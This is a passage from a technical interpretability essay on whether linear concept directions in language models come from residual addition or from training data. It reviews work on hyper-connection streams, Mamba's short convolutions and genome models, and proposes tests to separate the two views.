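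An earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues doesn't show that constrained models need mixing, although it seems to conflict with these results. It found that mixing supplied most of the benefit of unconstrained hyper-connections. With uniform read and write weights, learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the full design. But doubly stochastic mixing would have had no effect in that experiment. The streams start as identical copies and uniform weights give them identical updates, so mixing them in proportions that sum to 1 returns the same streams. The benefit must have started with rows that did not sum to 1, which the doubly stochastic constraint rules out. Such rows let old content fade faster in some streams than in others.

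Mixing doesn't always approach the identity. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added four streams to a pretrained text encoder and fine-tuned it. In their standard version, the average diagonal entry of H_res stayed near its starting value of 0.48, where an identity matrix would give 1 and complete mixing 0.25. Perhaps training often leaves the mixing close to where it started, which was the identity in the model Liu and colleagues studied.

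Some developers have dropped mixing altogether. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, report that a version with H_res fixed to the identity performs about as well as DeepSeek's design, and that several recent large language models use it. Each stream s in such a model is simply

xₛ = e + qₛ₁m₁ + qₛ₂m₂ + … + qₛ_L m_L

where q is the write weight for that stream and layer. This is an ordinary residual stream with its own weights on a shared set of layer outputs. The architecture view then predicts stable directions in each stream as well as in the average, provided the weights don't vary too much between tokens.

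Li and colleagues also let different parts of a layer, such as groups of attention heads, read and write with separate weights, some of which can be slightly negative. A group can then write a vector to one stream and subtract some of it from another. Even with no mixing, the model can therefore store information in the differences between streams while adding little or nothing to their average.

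### Removing streams and putting them back

Similar streams may still differ in how much the model relies on them. To measure this, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter language model with DeepSeek's design and four streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer while keeping the mixing matrices as they were in the undisturbed run. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated

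recovery = 1 − (KL divergence with one stream restored) / (KL divergence with both removed)

The table shows the average recovery across layers.

| Stream still removed | Restoring 0 | Restoring 1 | Restoring 2 | Restoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 84.4% | – | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 58.5% | – | 71.5% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 66.6% | 72.8% | – |

Streams 0 and 2 could largely make up for each other. When both were missing, restoring stream 0 repaired 80.6% of the damage and restoring stream 2 repaired 74.8%. When streams 1 and 3 were missing, restoring stream 3 repaired almost 16 percentage points more of the damage than restoring stream 1. Stream 1 was the less useful stream in every pair that included it. Peng and colleagues found no pair that was useful only together.

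High recovery doesn't necessarily mean that one stream can replace the other. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the token scores. If two streams push the scores equally far in the same direction, removing one increases the divergence by a quarter as much as removing both. Restoring either stream therefore gives a recovery of 75%, and the two recoveries add up to 150%. If the streams had unrelated effects, the recoveries would add up to 100%. The six pairs in the table have totals between 138% and 155%. Removing a whole stream is too large a change for the rule to hold exactly, but the totals suggest that the effects of all the streams overlap considerably.

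That overlap fits the architecture view, which treats the streams as copies of one additive stream. It also fits the data view, because streams trained on the same text could easily contain the same concepts. The experiment measured changes in the model's predictions and didn't test whether any concept had a direction. The model was also fairly weak, and only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that it could answer them correctly.

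### Dominant and specialised streams

Alimaskina and colleagues came closer to studying concepts by training sparse crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe several sets of activations with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction vector in each of the four streams, and they assigned the feature to the stream where its vector was longest.

From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to one stream. The layers also read from and wrote to mainly this stream, and its activations grew much larger than the other streams'. The researchers think a small early advantage reinforces itself, since a larger stream contributes more to each layer's input. This evidence suggests that a four-stream model can behave much like an ordinary transformer, with the other three streams playing only a minor role.

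However, the feature count may exaggerate how concentrated the concepts are. If one stream were three times another and the researchers didn't first rescale the activations, every feature's direction would be three times as long in the larger stream. All the features would then be counted as belonging to the larger stream, although a linear probe could read each concept equally well from either. Like sparse autoencoders, crosscoders assume linear directions.

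The dominance depends partly on how training begins. When Alimaskina and colleagues multiplied the initial copies of the embedding by slightly different learned factors, the streams ended up more equal in size. The larger model with DeepSeek's design also improved, with perplexity falling from 24.61 to 22.78.

Agarwal and colleagues produced a clearer division by giving the streams different objectives. They trained their text encoder to find documents in two ways, by matching important words and by matching overall meaning. Both objectives used the average of all four streams in the standard version, while each used its own pair of streams in the specialised version. The average search score on 13 benchmarks was 0.441 in the standard version and 0.453 in the specialised one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

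The specialised streams stayed similar through most of the network and separated in the final layers, where cosine similarity was about 0.99 between streams with the same objective and about 0.26 between streams with different objectives. Mixing between streams also weakened in those layers. The benefit of specialisation was just as large when the researchers retrained both versions with H_res fixed to the identity, so it probably came from the read and write weights.

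The architecture and training texts were the same in both versions, so the difference shows that the training objective can affect where information is stored. It is less clear whether the specialised streams represent different concepts. The cosine similarities compare averages over tokens, so adding a constant vector to one stream would lower them without affecting what a linear probe could read. CKA, which ignores constant shifts and rotations, stayed close to 1 throughout the network. Activations with many dimensions can inflate CKA, but the streams may still contain much the same geometry in different coordinates.

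*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) fixes which components write to each stream before training. In its small language model, attention writes to one stream, which starts as the word embeddings, and MLPs write to a second, which starts at zero. Removing the first stream from the trained model raised the loss by 36%, and removing the second raised it by 9.5%. The sum of the two streams is an ordinary residual stream, so this design can't test whether linear directions need addition either.

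In one variant, Kerce and Fox froze the first stream so it kept the original embeddings at every layer, and the loss hardly changed (2.66 instead of 2.67). A probe on the frozen stream can find only what was already in the embeddings, so any concept that depends on context has to appear in the other stream. Comparing the two streams could show which directions come from single-word statistics and which the layers create.

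### Unconstrained and non-linear mixing

A better test of the two views would compare constrained and unconstrained mixing. Xie and colleagues have already trained suitable models. They built three versions of their 27-billion-parameter model, one with ordinary residual connections, one with unconstrained hyper-connections, and one with constrained hyper-connections. These scored 59.0%, 63.0% and 63.4% respectively on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The unconstrained model clearly learned to use language, unlike the small transformer from which Jeong and colleagues removed the residual connections.

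Researchers could train probes for the same concepts in all three versions and measure accuracy on the joined streams, accuracy on the average of the streams, and how well a probe from one layer works at later layers. If addition keeps directions stable, the unconstrained model should do worse on the last two measures. If the training text determines which concepts have directions, accuracy on the joined streams should be similar in all three versions, and higher for common concepts than for rare ones.

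But unconstrained mixing is still linear when its weights are fixed. If the matrix is invertible, mixing can move or stretch a concept's direction in the joined streams but can't turn it into a curve. A drop in accuracy on the joined streams would have to come from something else, such as weights that vary between tokens or layers that write in a different form. The comparison would therefore be better evidence about whether directions stay the same from layer to layer than about why they exist.

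Non-linear mixing would be a more demanding test. An engineer could replace H_res, the matrix that mixes the streams, with a small non-linear network between layers, then train this model and an ordinary transformer on the same text until they predict it equally well. Both models should keep the same linear readout, so that only the mixing differs. No combination of the streams would be guaranteed to grow by addition, so the argument from addition predicts fewer or less stable directions in the middle layers. The data view predicts that concepts with strong statistical patterns in the text would keep their directions.

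## Sequence models with local convolution

Hyper-connections mix several streams at one token. A short convolution instead mixes each token's activations with those of the few tokens before it:

yₜ = W₀xₜ + W₁xₜ₋₁ + W₂xₜ₋₂ + W₃xₜ₋₃

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. In most language models each W is diagonal, so each entry of the vector, called a channel, has its own four weights and the channels don't mix. The weights are usually the same at every position in the text.

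Attention can also pass information between neighbours, but it does so inefficiently. The two-layer transformer that completes "Dursley", for example, needs its first layer just to copy each token to the next position. Allen-Zhu (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers to copy 500 tokens, while 16 numbers were enough with a convolution or a second layer.

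A convolution can rotate the direction that represents a concept because it rescales each channel differently. How much this matters depends on whether activations can also bypass the convolution.

### Where recent models put the convolution

*Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) describes short convolutions as standard in Mamba, Mamba-2 and the DeltaNet family. The 2025 hybrids Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next combine layers of these kinds with attention. Mamba-3, however, drops the convolution, as *Mamba-3 Part 1* explains, and *Mamba-3* (2026) describes a more powerful rule for updating the state.

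Liquid AI, a company that builds models for phones and laptops, relies on convolutions far more. In the smaller models in its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), ten of the 16 blocks use a three-token convolution and the other six use attention. The company searched for the best design within limits on speed and memory, and found that adding state-space layers did not improve quality. Its *Convolutional Multi-Hybrids for Edge Devices* introduces Hyena Edge, another model that relies heavily on convolutions.

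In June 2026, Sieberling and colleagues wrote that leading open-weight language models generally did not use short convolutions. A month later, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model with four convolutions in every layer. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains that they are meant to handle local information so that the other parts of the layer don't have to. But Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* point out that the release includes no experiment isolating the convolutions' effect.

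| Model | Where the convolution acts |
|---|---|
| Mamba, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet | On the input to the recurrent state |
| LFM2 | In place of attention in most blocks |
| Inkling | On attention's keys and values, and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers |
| Marin 535B-A23B | On attention's keys, and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers |

All these models keep the convolution inside a residual branch. In Mamba, it comes early in the branch, and in Inkling some of the convolutions come at the end:

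hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + f(conv(hₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + conv(f(hₗ))

Either way, hₗ itself reaches the next layer unchanged. A convolution on the main path would look like this instead:

hₗ₊₁ = conv(hₗ) + fₗ(hₗ)

None of the models in the table has this design, which limits what they can reveal about the architecture view.

### What a convolution does to a concept direction

Adding a concept direction v to the activations at one token changes the convolution's output by W₀v at that token, W₁v at the next and W₂v at the one after. These changes don't depend on the text, so the concept reaches each later token along a fixed direction, though that direction usually differs from v.

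For example, suppose v is (1, 1) and the two channels weight the previous token by 0.9 and 0.1. At the next token, v appears as (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original v.

A probe fitted before the convolution can now fail when applied after it. Let the activations be (c + n, c − n), where c is the concept, either +1 or −1, and n is unrelated to it. A probe that adds the channels gets 2c, because n cancels out. If c is 1 and n is −2, the activations are (−1, 3) and the probe returns 2. The convolution multiplies the first channel by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, which gives (−0.9, 0.3). The same probe then returns −0.6, which has the wrong sign. A refitted probe divides each channel by its factor before adding them, and returns 2 again.

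Refitting the probe would not help if the second weight were zero, because the second channel's information would be lost and no probe could separate c from n. Even with a weight of 0.1, the refitted probe has to multiply the second channel by ten, which also magnifies whatever the other tokens contributed to it.

Turning the direction can also be useful. Suppose the previous and current tokens each represent gender along (1, 1), with +1 for female and −1 for male. The table compares two convolutions. The first has weights of (0.9, 0.1) for the previous token and (0.1, 0.9) for the current one. The second has weights of (0.5, 0.5) for both tokens.

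| Previous token | Current token | Different weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Giving all channels the same weight preserves the direction exactly, but the result no longer shows which token was female. If the weights differ between channels, a linear probe can read either token's gender. This probably explains why Allen-Zhu found that equal weights can make a model worse, while even fixed random weights for each channel improved it considerably. With thousands of channels, weights with random signs would put the previous token's concepts nearly at right angles to the current token's. Later layers can evidently learn to use concepts even after an arbitrary filter has changed their directions.

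Some convolutions have their own residual link, which adds the input back before the rest of the branch. If the weights for the current token are (0.9, 0.1), the link changes the direction at that token to (1.9, 1.1) and raises its cosine similarity with v from 0.78 to 0.97. It doesn't change the copies that reach later tokens. Allen-Zhu found that training was slower and less stable without the link.

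### Gates, filters that change and long convolutions

The calculation is exact only for the convolution. Mamba then applies SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, which can distort a fixed direction much as ReLU does in image networks. *LaTIM* (2025) notes that SiLU prevents the input to Mamba-1's recurrence from being split exactly into a sum of contributions from earlier tokens.

LFM2 multiplies the activations by one set of gates before the convolution and another after it. Both sets depend on the text, so the same concept can reach the next token along different directions in different sentences.

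In the dynamic convolutions of Sieberling and colleagues, the filter depends on the token that receives the information. Their example is "the old can opener" and "the old can swim", where the last word determines how the earlier ones fit together. If "opener" has weights of (0.9, 0.1) for the previous token and "swim" has (0.1, 0.9), then v arrives as (0.9, 0.1) in one phrase and (0.1, 0.9) in the other, and the cosine similarity between them is only 0.22. One probe can still read both because the channels add up to 1 in each, but it could not if one filter were the negative of the other.

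These filters seem to help. In a model with about 1.8 billion parameters, perplexity was 11.71 without convolutions, 11.50 with fixed ones and 11.24 with dynamic ones.

Models in the Hyena family combine gates with long convolutions, whose filters can cover all the preceding text. The filters have separate weights for each distance, so a concept from 500 tokens ago may be represented in a quite different direction from the same concept five tokens ago. A probe for "this concept appeared earlier" works across distances only if those directions share a component.

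### Predictions

On the data view, if a concept has a strong statistical pattern in the text, a refitted linear probe should be able to read it after a convolution, though its direction may change. The architecture view also predicts that one probe should work across many layers if the residual path bypasses the convolution, but not if the convolution is on the main path. With the weights in the example, three convolutions on the main path would shrink v at its own token to (0.729, 0.001), almost erasing the second channel.

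Both explanations are consistent with a concept moving to a later token, because convolutions move information between tokens. Finding a concept one position late is therefore not evidence for or against either explanation.

In all current models, a residual connection bypasses the convolution, so both explanations predict readable concepts in the residual stream. Examining the activations inside the branch, just after the convolution, would be more informative because the original vector is no longer present there unless the convolution has its own residual link.

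### Mamba's one-position shift

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, using two-sentence prompts. In one prompt, "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren" go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the text stops before the recipient's name. The next word should be "Lucas". Layer 39 was a bottleneck for this task.

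In layer 39, each name enters the recurrent state one token late, so the information about "Isaac" enters at the comma. To test whether an earlier layer had moved it there, the researchers replaced the convolution's inputs one at a time with inputs from a prompt containing a different name. At the token after the name, the input from the previous token was the one that mattered. The convolution in layer 39 therefore causes the shift.

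They then tested whether the names had directions after the convolution and SiLU. For each name and each place in the prompt, they averaged 50 to 100 activation vectors. Subtracting the old name's average from the vector and adding the new name's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. Replacing the vector with the new name's average worked less well, which suggests the vector also holds other information that the first method leaves intact.

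The direction for a name differed between the first and second sentences. Averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but worked much less well for names in the second, where they appear for the second time. The convolution can't explain the difference, because it reaches back only two tokens in this model (the weights for the third token back are all zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code), so some earlier layer must have marked the names as repeats.

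This is good evidence that a concept can have a usable direction just after a convolution, in a part of the network that the residual path bypasses. It is weaker evidence about where the direction came from, because each name is a single token with its own embedding, and the residual stream could have carried that name's direction as far as layer 39. The researchers also didn't measure the same directions before the convolution, so we don't know how far the convolution rotated them.

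Wang and colleagues, who matched features between Pythia and Mamba, found the same shift in a different task and a smaller model. They gave Mamba-130M sequences that contain the token pair A B once and then A again, so the model should predict B. They traced how it does this using path patching, which replaces activations along only one chosen route through the network.

The recurrent state in layer 17 had the largest effect on the prediction. Changing that state's input made a substantial difference only at the token *after* B. In "Dursley said", for instance, the model would store the link between the two halves of the name at "said". Changing either A or B in the convolution's input at that token sharply affected the answer, so the convolution combines the two. It also has to keep them distinguishable, which it could do by using different weights for different channels, as in the table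 of genders.

Transformers solve the task without this delay. Mamba could in principle do the same, because the convolution's input at B already includes both A and B. Neither study explains the delay in Mamba. Mamba-3 would be a useful comparison because it has no separate convolution, although its new recurrence might also delay information.

The delay matters to anyone who wants to read or steer these models. In layer 39, a probe on the input to the recurrence at "Isaac" would read the wrong token. A probe on the residual stream wouldn't have this problem, because the convolution doesn't remove anything from it.

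### Genome models

Researchers can separate the effect of the data from that of the readout better in genome models than in language models. DNA has only four letters, so the readout of a model that predicts the next letter needs to distinguish only four main outcomes. No pair of DNA letters marks a gene or a virus the way "king" and "queen" mark gender, so a direction for such a concept would need another explanation.

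*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) looked for features in HyenaDNA, a small long-convolution model trained on the human genome. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the third layer, using sequences of 32,000 letters. They then checked whether its features were active (above a threshold of 0.15) at known sites on chromosome 14 where proteins attach to DNA and control genes. They scored each match by precision and recall.

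Binding sites may be unusually easy for a convolution to represent, however. Biologists typically predict them by adding up one score for each letter in a short stretch of DNA. Suppose a protein prefers the sequence TAC. A convolution with one channel per letter can give a weight of 1 to a T two positions back, an A one position back and a C at the current position, and zero to everything else. The channels then sum to 3 when the sequence is TAC. One convolution and one linear probe can therefore compute the biologists' score without learning anything else about genomes. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of any match comes from training.

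Evo 2 is a much larger genome model that combines several kinds of convolution with attention. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) applied supervised probes and a sparse autoencoder to the 7-billion-parameter version. The autoencoder turns the 4,096 activations in layer 26 into 32,768 features. The researchers averaged each feature over all the letters in each stretch of DNA, then looked for features that were consistently more active in the stretches of interest.

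They chose and displayed the features using the same data, so they describe the matches as candidates rather than confirmed results. This caution is necessary because, with 32,768 features and a 5% significance threshold, more than 1,600 would pass by chance. The paper also cites earlier work in which an Evo 2 feature tracked prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into bacteria. Prophages are more interesting evidence for the data view than binding sites because they are too long for a simple letter-by-letter score.

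Still, sparse autoencoders assume that features are linear, and prophages might have an unusual mix of DNA letters that a simple average could detect. The results weaken the idea that concept directions come only from choices between output tokens, but they can't rule out the residual stream as a cause, because both genome models have residual connections.

### What nobody has tested

No one appears to have published a study of concept directions in LFM2, Hyena Edge, Inkling or Marin, or reported how far the convolutions in any language model turn a known concept direction. For models with public weights, this would be easy to calculate by applying the filter to the direction and measuring the angle.

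Suitable pairs of models already exist. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained ordinary transformers with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, along with versions that have convolutions at four points in every layer. The two models in each pair learned from the same text in the same order, and all 16 models are public. The convolutions add at most 0.15% to the parameter count, yet at the largest size they cut the training text needed for a given MMLU score by about 30%. Researchers could fit probes to both models in a pair and check how well each probe works at other layers. The versions with convolutions also encode token positions differently, so researchers would have to account for that when comparing the results.

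But these convolutions are inside residual branches too, so both views predict that the probes will work. To separate the views, someone would have to train a model with convolutions on the main path. Each convolution could start with a weight of 1 for the current token and 0 for the others, which would leave the activations unchanged. If the weights then moved away from those values, the architecture view predicts that a probe from one layer would soon fail at later ones. Probes refitted at those layers might still work, because a fixed convolution is linear. Dynamic convolutions on the main path would be a harder test, because no fixed matrix would connect one layer to the next. The data view would still predict that common concepts remain linearly readable.
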